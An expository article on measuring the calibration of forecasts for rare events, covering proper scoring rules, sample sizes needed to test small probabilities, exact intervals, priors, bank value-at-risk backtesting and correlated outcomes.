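# Measuring Calibration on Rare Events and Very Small Probabilities

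## What it means for a one percent forecast to be right

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. People who rely on forecasts from weather services, insurers, intelligence analysts or entrants in forecasting tournaments want to know whether events called 30 percent likely happen about 30 times in a hundred. Checking this is routine for probabilities in the middle of the scale, but hard for small probabilities (one percent or less), because there are few occurrences to compare with the forecasts.

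Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If each event really had a 1 percent chance, the probability of this result would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. It would be 90 percent if the true chance were 0.1 percent, and 13 percent if it were 2 percent. The result becomes very surprising only when the true chance is around 5 percent, where its probability is about 0.6 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the forecasts being far too low, but we can't tell from it whether 1 percent was right, half of what it should have been, or ten times too high. Distinguishing these possibilities takes hundreds of forecasts at 1 percent and thousands at 0.1 percent.

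### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, over a long run, 30 percent of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30 percent happen, and likewise for every other probability. This definition compares forecasts with outcomes without using a "true" probability of, say, rain on a given day. Dawid doubted that anyone could identify a set of days alike in all relevant respects from which to calculate one.

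A forecaster can be calibrated in this sense by knowing only the base rate, which is the share of cases in a defined class in which the event happens, and stating it every time. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster always says 50 percent, while another has a crystal ball and always correctly says 0 or 100 percent. Both are calibrated, but the first lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

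Calibrated forecasts of rare events can also differ in how useful they are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 events happen. One forecaster assigns 1 percent to every event. Another assigns 9.1 percent to 1,000 of the events and 0.1 percent to the other 9,000, and 91 events happen in the first group and 9 in the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster could help an insurer decide which policies to worry about.

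Forecasts can also discriminate well without being calibrated, and for small probabilities this is more dangerous than the reverse. Discrimination is usually shown with the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots, for every possible warning threshold, the share of events caught against the share of non-events that set off a false alarm. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the curve stays the same under any transformation that keeps the forecasts in order. Dividing all of the second forecaster's probabilities by ten would make every number ten times too small but leave the curve unchanged, so a good ranking of risks is no evidence that their level is right.

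Calibration also comes in grades, which Dawid sets out from weak to strong:

- The average forecast matches the overall frequency of the events.
- The match holds separately for each stated value, such as all the 1 percent forecasts.
- It holds in any subset that the tester picks without regard to the outcomes or to the forecaster's information, such as every second day. The forecaster who always says 50 percent fails here.
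- It holds in any subset that the tester picks using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

A theorem shows that if two forecasters work from the same information and both pass the last grade, their probabilities must converge as the sequence of forecasts grows. This gives some meaning to the idea of a correct probability, relative to a body of information. But the theorem is about the limit of an infinite sequence, and a tester is furthest from that limit when events are rare. If a tester divides a record of 1,000 one percent forecasts into ten equal subsets, each should contain about one event.

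### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and the average over many forecasts measures calibration and discrimination together. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A lower score is better under both formulas. The second simplifies to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

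The first rule comes from Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to hedge or game it. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice those from the formula above. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Someone who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by forecasting 30 percent every time, for a score of 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

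A rule that removes the temptation to hedge is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster states what he or she believes. For the Brier score this takes one line to check. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term vanishes only at p = q, so forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Absolute error, |p − y|, instead rewards understating small probabilities. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any belief q below one half, so a forecaster who believed 1 percent would do best to forecast zero. The misclassification rate counts only how often a forecast fell on the wrong side of 50 percent, so it gives forecasts of 0.1 percent and 40 percent the same score.

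Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average of a proper score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score that a constant forecast of the base rate would have earned. For both forecasters of the 10,000 events, miscalibration is zero and uncertainty is 0.0099 on the Brier score. The one who says 1 percent throughout scores exactly 0.0099, and the one who separates the cases scores 0.0092. This gain is real but would be too small to notice in an average that also included ordinary questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a worked example of this weakness.

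### Why errors near zero are ratios

The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent can matter more to a decision than the equal difference between 50 and 50.9 percent. Suppose an event would cost its victim $1 million, and a $5,000 precaution would prevent the whole loss. The expected loss is $10,000 at a probability of 1 percent and $1,000 at 0.1 percent, so the precaution is worth buying only in the first case. Moving from 50 to 50.9 percent raises the expected loss from $500,000 to $509,000, which would change few decisions.

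For this reason it helps to put probabilities on a scale that spreads out the small ones. The log-odds of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Expected loss on $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | $500,000 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | $1,000 |

Near zero, each tenfold cut in the probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and the log-odds have no lower limit. Raising the probability from 50 to 50.9 percent changes the log-odds by 0.036. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent is also a change of 0.9 percentage points, but it moves the log-odds more than sixty times as far.

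Error measures based on differences make large relative errors on rare events look small. If a forecaster repeatedly says 0.1 percent for events that happen 1 percent of the time, the forecasts are too low by a factor of ten, but the average gap between forecast and frequency is only 0.009, which would be a very good result for election forecasts. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration error, notes that the usual measures change scale with the base rate, so a small value may reflect good calibration or merely a rare event.

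A ratio avoids the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, divide the number of events that happened by the sum of their forecast probabilities. A result of 1 is ideal, and a result of 10 means that the events happened ten times as often as forecast. The forecaster who gave 1 percent to each of 100 events, none of which happened, has a sum of 1 and a ratio of 0. One event would have made the ratio 1, and two would have made it 2. The ratio measures the right thing, but a single event can change it greatly when the record is this short.

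### Yes/no events and the tails of distributions

Some small probabilities are for an event that either happens or does not, such as a bank failing this year or a treaty collapsing. Others come from a forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, where the forecaster gives a whole distribution and the small probabilities are in its far tail. A tail forecast needs a more extensive test because it gives probabilities for a range of values rather than for a single event.

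Allen and colleagues break the claim in two. For a high threshold t and any further amount x,

P(rain > t + x) = P(rain > t) × P(rain > t + x, given rain > t).

The first factor concerns occurrence, or how often the rain passes the threshold t. The second concerns severity, or how far beyond t the rain goes. Each needs its own test, because a forecaster can get one right and the other badly wrong. A forecaster who understates every probability beyond t by the same factor, even a factor of a thousand, can still describe the severity perfectly. Suppose instead that two analysts each give a 1 percent probability to a loss above $1 million, but one expects such a loss to average $1.1 million and the other $11 million. Their estimates of the expected loss from such events differ tenfold, yet a record of only whether losses exceeded $1 million cannot distinguish between them.

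Forecasts can pass the ordinary checks and still be unreliable for rare events. The rainfall study by Allen and colleagues compared 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts with measurements from 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts were sets of 51 runs of a weather model, and counting runs gives zero probability to any amount above the wettest one. The team therefore also tried a smoothed version and two statistical corrections fitted to past forecasts. One correction assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier upper tail. Both made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall, and the logistic version's average score was about 1 percent better than the other's. But at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, which rainfall exceeds in about 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 measurements, the logistic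 version was badly off because its upper tail was too light.

The extreme value version did much better. At 15 millimetres it comfortably passed the severity test but narrowly failed the occurrence test (a p-value of 0.04, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and at 5 and 10 millimetres it failed the severity test. These tests treat all the forecasts as independent, but neighbouring stations often get the same storm, so the exact p-values deserve little weight. The gap between the two corrections is a more reliable result. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) acknowledges that the theory concerns ever higher thresholds, while any actual test has to stop at a finite one, so even passing both tests at 15 millimetres would be weak evidence about calibration at 150 millimetres.

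Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that calibration on yes/no events either does not carry over to quantities with extreme tails or misleads people who try to apply it to them, because what matters to a business is how much it loses. This is a sound warning against inferring severity from a yes/no record. The record is still useful, though, because losses depend on whether an event occurs as well as on how severe it is, and for an event with no meaningful degrees, only occurrence matters.

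### A probability belongs to a class of forecasts

A single event given a 1 percent probability either happens or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the forecast was right. The forecast can only be checked as a member of a class. There are two possible classes, and people often confuse them.

A one percent forecast depends partly on the class of similar events from which the forecaster gets the number. Dawid uses the example of the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or also account for smoking, drinking and exercise, and the rate changes with the factors included. Adding more factors does not obviously lead to a stable value, and it shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. It arises sooner for rare events, because a narrow class may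 contain no past cases.

The forecasts a tester groups together need not be about similar events. Dawid's 1982 definition of calibration does not require repeated trials under constant conditions, so a tester may combine bank failures, floods and coups if the same person gave them all 1 percent. This makes testing possible where no single kind of event recurs often enough. But the result applies only to the group as a whole, so a forecaster whose probabilities were too high for floods and too low for coups could still come out calibrated.

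If a forecaster's 1 percent events have happened 5 percent of the time, a listener has good reason to distrust the next 1 percent forecast, provided it was made in much the same way as the earlier ones. The record alone cannot establish that it was. Frank Lad's position in *The calibration question* (1984) seems too strong as practical advice. He argued that long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event, and that calibration is a property of a person's whole body of opinion.

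A single outcome still provides some evidence. Suppose the dispute is whether an event has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance. If the event happens, the outcome favours 10 percent by ten to one, so someone who had thought 1 percent ten times as credible as 10 percent should now find them equally credible. If it does not happen, the outcome favours 1 percent by only 1.1 to one. Neither outcome refutes the 1 percent forecast, because events with a 1 percent chance do happen.

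A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 from four institutions, and those of the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite average logarithmic score. This can happen only if the agency at least once assigned zero probability to what then happened. If it had assigned 0.01 percent instead, the same outcome would have been very strong evidence against the forecast but would not have refuted it.

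## How many forecasts it takes to check a small probability

The number of forecasts needed depends on what the tester wants to find out. If none of the events happens, about 300 forecasts are enough to conclude that the true rate is not above 1 percent. Finding out that events given a 1 percent probability actually happen 2 percent of the time takes 800 to 900 forecasts. For a probability of 0.1 percent, both tests need about ten times as many forecasts.

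### Records with no events

If n unrelated events each have a true chance p, the probability that none of them happens is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to exclude any rate that would produce an empty record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1 percent, n comes to 298.1, so it takes 299 forecasts without an event to exclude a higher rate. For 0.1 percent it takes 2,995. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular serious complication. After 300 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent.

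The record has to be longer if any of the forecast events occur. With one event, it takes 473 forecasts to exclude rates above 1 percent, and with two it takes 628.

This bound is a poor test of calibration. A forecaster whose 1 percent events happen 1 percent of the time should see about three of them in 299 forecasts, and has only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Even if the true rate is 0.5 percent, the chance of seeing none is only 22 percent. Reliability engineers have the same problem with their "three times rule", under which a system that must run 100 hours between failures has to complete a 300-hour test without failing. The STAT T&E COE, a US defence centre that advises on test design, warns that the rule gives the tester no control over a good system's chance of passing, which should usually be at least 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of seeing no events in 299 forecasts,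 the true rate would have to be about 0.07 percent.

People also tend to use the bound as if it were an estimate, which is pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism grows when several bounds are combined. Suppose an engineer tests ten components 300 times each and sees no failures. The bound for each component is 1 percent, and adding them gives 10 percent for the chance that at least one fails. But the 3,000 trials together support a bound of about 1 percent on that chance.

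### Exact and normal intervals

When a few events have happened, the tester usually wants a lower limit as well as an upper one. The textbook interval for x events in n forecasts relies on the normal distribution:

x/n ± 1.96 √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n].

With no events, the square root is zero and the interval contains only 0, even though a hundred forecasts can't prove the event impossible. The exact binomial interval avoids this by using the probability of each count directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer events would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more events would have a 2.5 percent chance.

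| Record | Normal 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 of 300 | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0.21% to 2.9% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

(The upper limit in the first row is 3.6 percent rather than 3 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent at each end.)

The normal interval's negative lower limits are obviously wrong, but its upper limits are the more dangerous error because they are too low. With a true rate of 1 percent and 100 forecasts, no events occur 37 percent of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true rate. As a result, it contains the true rate only about 63 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time whatever that rate is, though it is somewhat wider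 than necessary. By ten events the two intervals are fairly close, but the normal interval is still too low.

### Detecting a rate twice as high as stated

It is harder to test whether a forecaster's 1 percent events actually happen 2 percent of the time. The tester has to choose how often the test will wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster, usually 5 percent of the time, and how often it will detect a forecaster whose events happen twice as often as stated. The second rate is the power of the test, and it is commonly set at 80 percent.

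Write p₀ for the stated probability and p₁ for the rate to detect. By the normal approximation, the number of events has mean np₀ and standard deviation √[np₀(1 − p₀)] if the forecaster is calibrated. A one-sided 5 percent test rejects when the count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above that mean. To reach 80 percent power, the mean under p₁ must lie a further 0.842 of its own standard deviations above the cut-off. Solving for n gives

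n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For 1 and 2 percent this comes to 793 forecasts. The approximation gives slightly too few, because event counts are whole numbers and their distribution is skewed. With 800 forecasts, an exact binomial test needs a cut-off of 14 events to keep the false-positive rate below 5 percent, which gives it a power of about 73 percent. Reaching 80 percent power takes 905 forecasts and a cut-off of 15 events.

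| Stated probability | Forecasts with no event needed to exclude a higher rate | Forecasts needed to detect a doubled rate (normal approximation) | The same, by an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 69 | 78 |
| 1% | 299 | 793 | 905 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,030 | 9,060 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 80,400 | 90,600 |

A test of small probabilities needs enough forecasts that a calibrated forecaster would expect to see about nine events. Each tenfold cut in the probability therefore multiplies the number of forecasts needed by ten. Someone who answers a hundred questions a year would need nine years to test forecasts of 1 percent and ninety years to test forecasts of 0.1 percent. Earthquake researchers shorten the wait by pooling data from many sites.

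Large errors are much easier to detect. If events called 1 percent happen 10 percent of the time, 29 forecasts give an 80 percent chance of seeing at least two events. If the forecasts were calibrated, that chance would be only about 3 percent. For events called 0.1 percent, detecting a tenfold error this way takes 299 forecasts. So a record too short to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2 percent may still be long enough to catch a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten, which is often the error that matters.

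Probabilities that are too high are harder to detect than ones that are too low. By the same formula, it takes about 2,000 forecasts to show that events given a 1 percent chance happen only 0.5 percent of the time, because the tester has to notice a shortfall in events that would be rare anyway.

### Short records and the choice of prior

A record of a hundred forecasts without an event is only about 2.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent, so it is weak evidence for the lower rate. Even if the events were impossible, the record would be only 2.7 times as likely as at 1 percent. Someone who initially thought 1 percent ten times as credible as 0.1 percent should still think it about four times as credible.

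Bayesian statistics makes this dependence on the starting point explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what he or she believes about the rate before seeing the record, and updates it to a posterior. A convenient family of priors for this purpose is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a events in a + b cases. After x events in n forecasts, the posterior mean is

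(a + x) / (a + b + n).

A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an analyst with no information about the rate, has a = b = 0.5. After 100 forecasts with no events, the uniform prior gives a mean of 1/102, or about 1 percent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of two, and the test in the previous table needs 905 forecasts to detect an error that large. With 100 events in 10,000 forecasts, the estimates would be 1.010 and 1.005 percent, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

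Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that such priors are not really uninformative when no event has happened. Both put half of their probability on rates above 50 percent, which is absurd for most rare events. The paper's main example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's rate. The paper instead uses a prior with a mean equal to the old agent's rate and a 95 percent chance that the new rate is below 0.75 percent. The posterior mean is then 0.022 percent, and the 95 percent upper limit is 0.11 percent.

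The case for using background knowledge is strong, but this example shows how much the details of the prior can matter. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would have been a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Yet the estimate fell to about a seventh of its starting value. The prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, which puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero, so even a small number of patients without a reaction lowers the estimate a lot. If the prior had had the same mean but the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would barely have changed.

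Choosing a high estimate to be safe can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 in 250,000 newborns, so the chance that she had it depended heavily on the test's unknown false-positive rate. Using the observed rate of zero would have made the diagnosis certain. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 gives a chance of a little under 2 percent. With a prior based on medical advice, Winkler and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which gives about 5 percent. The high bound therefore made the illness look less likely than the evidence supported.

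### How supervisors test banks' one percent forecasts

Banks make 1 percent forecasts every trading day. A bank's 99 percent value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 percent of days. If the figure is $10 million, a loss above $10 million is a breach. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have counted each bank's breaches over about the most recent 250 trading days and raised the capital requirements of banks with too many. This counting procedure is called backtesting.

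A correct model should produce 2.5 breaches in 250 days. The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which publishes the exact binomial probabilities behind its thresholds in *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

| Breaches that count as a failure | Correct model fails | Model with a 2% breach rate passes | Model with a 3% breach rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
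| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No cut-off in the table is satisfactory. A cut-off of three rejects most bad models but also almost half of the good ones, while a cut-off of ten accepts the good models but also nearly every model with twice the claimed breach rate. The Basel Committee therefore uses three zones instead of a single cut-off. A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone, where the backtest adds nothing to its capital requirement. A bank with five to nine is in the amber zone, where the multiplier on its market risk capital rises from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and supervisors presume that the model is wrong.

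Five breaches are only about 2.7 times as likely under a 2 percent breach rate as under the correct 1 percent, while nine are about 44 times as likely. A penalty that grows with the number of breaches fits this evidence better than a pass-or-fail verdict at five breaches. The committee's original paper, *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), also lets a bank in the middle zone argue that its model is sound, but puts the burden of proof on the bank.

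The zones are still a weak test of calibration. A model with twice the claimed breach rate has a 44 percent chance of a green result in any one year, and a correct model has about the same chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five separate years. The committee accepted these limits because it thought an imperfect rule was better than leaving everything to supervisors' judgement. That seems right for a test that a bank faces repeatedly, but a forecaster with one record of 250 forecasts may not get a second test.

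The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a more formal version, and *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995) remains the standard reference for it. For x breaches in n days and a stated probability p, the test statistic is

LR = 2 ln{[(1 − x/n)/(1 − p)]^(n − x) × [(x/n)/p]^x}.

The test statistic compares how well the observed breach rate and the stated rate fit the record. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as the observed rate rises above or falls below the stated one. The tester rejects the model at the 5 percent level if the statistic exceeds 3.84, a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. With a stated rate of 1 percent and 250 days, five breaches give 1.96, six give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects the model at seven or more breaches.

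Formal tests still need a lot of data. In *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005), Sean Campbell of the Federal Reserve reports Kupiec's finding that one year of data gives about a 65 percent chance of detecting a bank whose breach rate is three times what it claims, and two years give about 90 percent. Campbell gives the yearly cut-off as eight breaches, but the 65 percent figure matches a cut-off of seven. With a cut-off of eight, the chance from the binomial table is slightly less than half.

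The test is also unreliable when breaches are few. With no breaches, the statistic is −2n ln(1 − p). For a stated probability of 0.5 percent over 250 days this is 2.5, below the cut-off, so a model that never produces a breach always passes. For 1 percent it is 5.0, so the test rejects the model, although a correct model has an 8.1 percent chance of a year without breaches. The chi-squared cut-off is only an approximation for large samples, so exact binomial probabilities are safer here.

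Simulations show this asymmetry. In *Testing the test*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti (2016) generated artificial trading results and tested models that misstated volatility by up to 30 percent. Kupiec's test was less likely to reject models that overstated risk than models that understated it, and the gap widened as the sample shrank or breaches became rarer. A supervisor may not mind this much, since an overcautious bank merely holds too much capital, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a forecaster's small probabilities are too high.

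### When the outcomes are not independent

These numbers are all correct only if the outcomes are independent. The Basel Committee named independence as the main assumption of its backtest and described how it can fail. If markets change abruptly, a model may produce many breaches within a few weeks, all for the same reason. Ten such breaches are weaker evidence against the model than ten from separate incidents.

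Clustered breaches can also be a sign of a fault in the forecasts. Suppose every breach is followed by another the next day. Campbell points out that the chance of a breach on such a day is then 100 percent, so a bank that still says 1 percent is ignoring what it has just seen, even if its total for the year is right. In the terms of Dawid's grades, it fails on a subset of days picked using information the forecaster had. A test by the economist Peter Christoffersen checks for this by comparing the share of breaches on days after a breach with the share on all other days. But a correct model has only two or three breaches a year, so there are only two or three days after a breach to examine.

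If the forecaster makes all the forecasts before learning any of the outcomes, clustered outcomes are not a fault in the forecasts. Suppose someone gives each of ten banks in each of 100 countries a 1 percent chance of failing this year. Every forecast could be correct and the failures could still come in groups, because banks in one country share the same recessions. These 1,000 forecasts therefore provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

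The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. If n forecasts fall into clusters of m, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation r, the number of events varies more than it would with independent outcomes, and its variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. The record is then worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With r = 0 this is n, and with r = 1 each cluster counts as one case. For the 1,000 bank forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. A correlation of 0.3 may sound modest, but for 1 percent events it means that once one bank in a country fails, each of the others has a 31 percent chance of failing too.

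If none of the 1,000 banks fails, the rule of three appears to exclude any rate above 0.3 percent. With an effective sample of 270, the bound is about 1.1 percent, so the record no longer excludes even the stated 1 percent. With forecasts clustered this way, detecting a doubled rate would take about 3,300 of them instead of 905.

These corrected figures are rough because the formula matches the variance of the count but not the exact probability of a record with no events, which depends on how the events cluster. The correlation is also hard to estimate from a record with few events, so the tester often has to assume a value or choose questions with few shared causes.

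## How scoring rules reward and punish small probabilities

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they penalize errors near zero very differently. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent adds the same expected penalty as forecasting 50.9 percent when the true chance is 50 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 87 times as much expected penalty as the second.

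### The same error under two scores

The cost of a mistake is the expected loss from stating p minus the expected loss from stating the true chance q. For the Brier score this is (p − q)², which depends only on the distance between the two numbers. For the logarithmic score it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which also depends on their ratio. If the true chance is 1 percent and the forecaster says 0.1 percent, the costs are

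Brier: (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081

Logarithmic: 0.01 ln 10 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.0141

If the true chance is 50 percent and the forecaster says 50.9, they are

Brier: (0.509 − 0.5)² = 0.000081

Logarithmic: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.509) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.491) = −0.00892 + 0.00908 = 0.000162

### A contest between 1 percent and 0.1 percent

In practice a tester doesn't know the true chance and can only compare forecasters with each other. Suppose Ann says 1 percent on every question and Bob says 0.1 percent.

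| Loss on one question | Ann (1%) | Bob (0.1%) | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | Ann, by 0.0179 |
| Brier, no event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Bob, by 0.000099 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 4.605 | 6.908 | Ann, by 2.303 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.01005 | 0.00100 | Bob, by 0.00905 |

Bob scores slightly better than Ann on each question where the event doesn't happen, and much worse when it does. Their Brier scores are equal when f, the share of questions on which the event happens, satisfies 0.017901f = 0.000099(1 − f), which gives f = 0.55 percent. Their logarithmic scores are equal at f = 0.39 percent. In a set of 1,000 questions, Bob therefore wins on both scores if there are three events or fewer, and Ann wins on both if there are six or more. With four or five events, Ann has the better logarithmic score and Bob the better Brier score.

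If the true rate is 1 percent, Ann's average lead on the Brier score is 0.000081 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.00179 across questions. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after (2 × 0.00179/0.000081)², or about 2,000 questions. On the logarithmic score, the average lead is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so about 1,100 questions are enough.

The logarithmic score is no better than the Brier score at extracting information from the record here. As long as each forecaster repeats a single number, both scores rank the forecasters by comparing the number of events with a cut-off. The logarithmic cut-off is lower, which favors Ann whichever forecaster is right. After 1,000 questions with a true rate of 1 percent, Bob wrongly leads 6.6 percent of the time on the Brier score and 1.0 percent of the time on the logarithmic score. With a true rate of 0.1 percent,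 Ann wrongly leads 0.06 percent of the time on the Brier score and 1.9 percent of the time on the logarithmic score.

The choice of score matters much more when the record also contains ordinary questions. Suppose the event happens in one of 100 rare-event questions, which puts Ann ahead by 0.0081 on the Brier score. Bob can erase this lead on a single mid-range question by saying 60 percent where Ann says 59 for an event that then happens. On the logarithmic score, Ann leads by 1.41, and Bob would have to say 60 percent where Ann says 15 to catch up on one such question. A Brier average over a typical tournament is therefore almost useless for judging who handles small probabilities better.

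### A score is an average over decisions

The reason for the difference is clearer when forecasts guide decisions. The $5,000 precaution that prevents a $1 million loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.5 percent, so the decision threshold, c, is 0.5 percent. If the true chance, q, is 1 percent, someone who trusts a forecast of 0.1 percent skips the precaution and is worse off by $5,000 on average. As a share of the possible loss, this is 0.005, or q − c. Someone with a threshold of 2 percent would skip the precaution either way, so trusting the forecast does them no harm. The error only hurts people whose thresholds lie between 0.1 and 1 percent.

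Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule, and every simple choice between two actions, as a special case. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use his theorem to show that a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses at all possible thresholds. When the forecast p is below the true chance q, the cost of the mistake is

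∫ (q − c) w(c) dc, taken from c = p to c = q,

where w(c) is the weight on threshold c. A constant weight of 2 gives (p − q)², the Brier result. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic one. *Every pooling rule has its world*, a 2026 paper on combining probabilities, checked the logarithmic case numerically: for each method of combining forecasts that *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) tried, the weighted decision losses matched the gap in logarithmic score to four decimal places.

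The logarithmic weight has a simple interpretation. As *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out, it spreads the thresholds evenly over the log-odds scale, so each tenfold range near zero counts about equally:

| Range of thresholds | Total Brier weight | Total logarithmic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0018 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.31 |
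| 1% to 10% | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.80 | 2.20 |

Under the Brier score, decisions with thresholds between 10 and 50 percent carry 44 times as much total weight as those with thresholds between 0.1 and 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, they carry slightly less total weight than the decisions with lower thresholds.

Buja and colleagues approximate the penalty for a small error as half the weight at the true chance times the squared error. The logarithmic weight is 4 at 50 percent and 101 at 1 percent, so an error of 0.9 percentage points should carry about 25 times the penalty at 1 percent that it does at 50 percent. The actual ratio is 87 because the error is too large for the approximation, as the weight rises from 101 to 1,001 between 1 and 0.1 percent.

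The right weights depend on the decisions being made. The Brier score treats every decision as having the same amount at stake, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. But people mostly act on very unlikely events when the possible loss is very large. If every precaution costs $1,000, a threshold of 10 percent means a possible loss of $10,000, and a threshold of 0.1 percent means $1 million. Weighting decisions by those losses multiplies the weight at threshold c by 1/c, which gives almost exactly the logarithmic weight when c is near zero. Buying insurance and planning for disasters are closer to this fixed-cost case.

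A tester isn't limited to these two sets of weights. Buja and colleagues describe a family of proper scores that runs from one even more sensitive to extreme probabilities than the logarithmic score to ones that concentrate on a chosen threshold. One member of the family has the weight 1/√(c(1 − c)), which also rises towards zero but keeps the largest possible loss finite, at about 1.57. In the contest between Ann and Bob, its break-even rate is 0.47 percent, between the other two. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) takes a similar approach for medical risk models and favours an asymmetric weight when the relevant thresholds are known. (Weighting the outcomes of a forecast distribution is a separate problem.)

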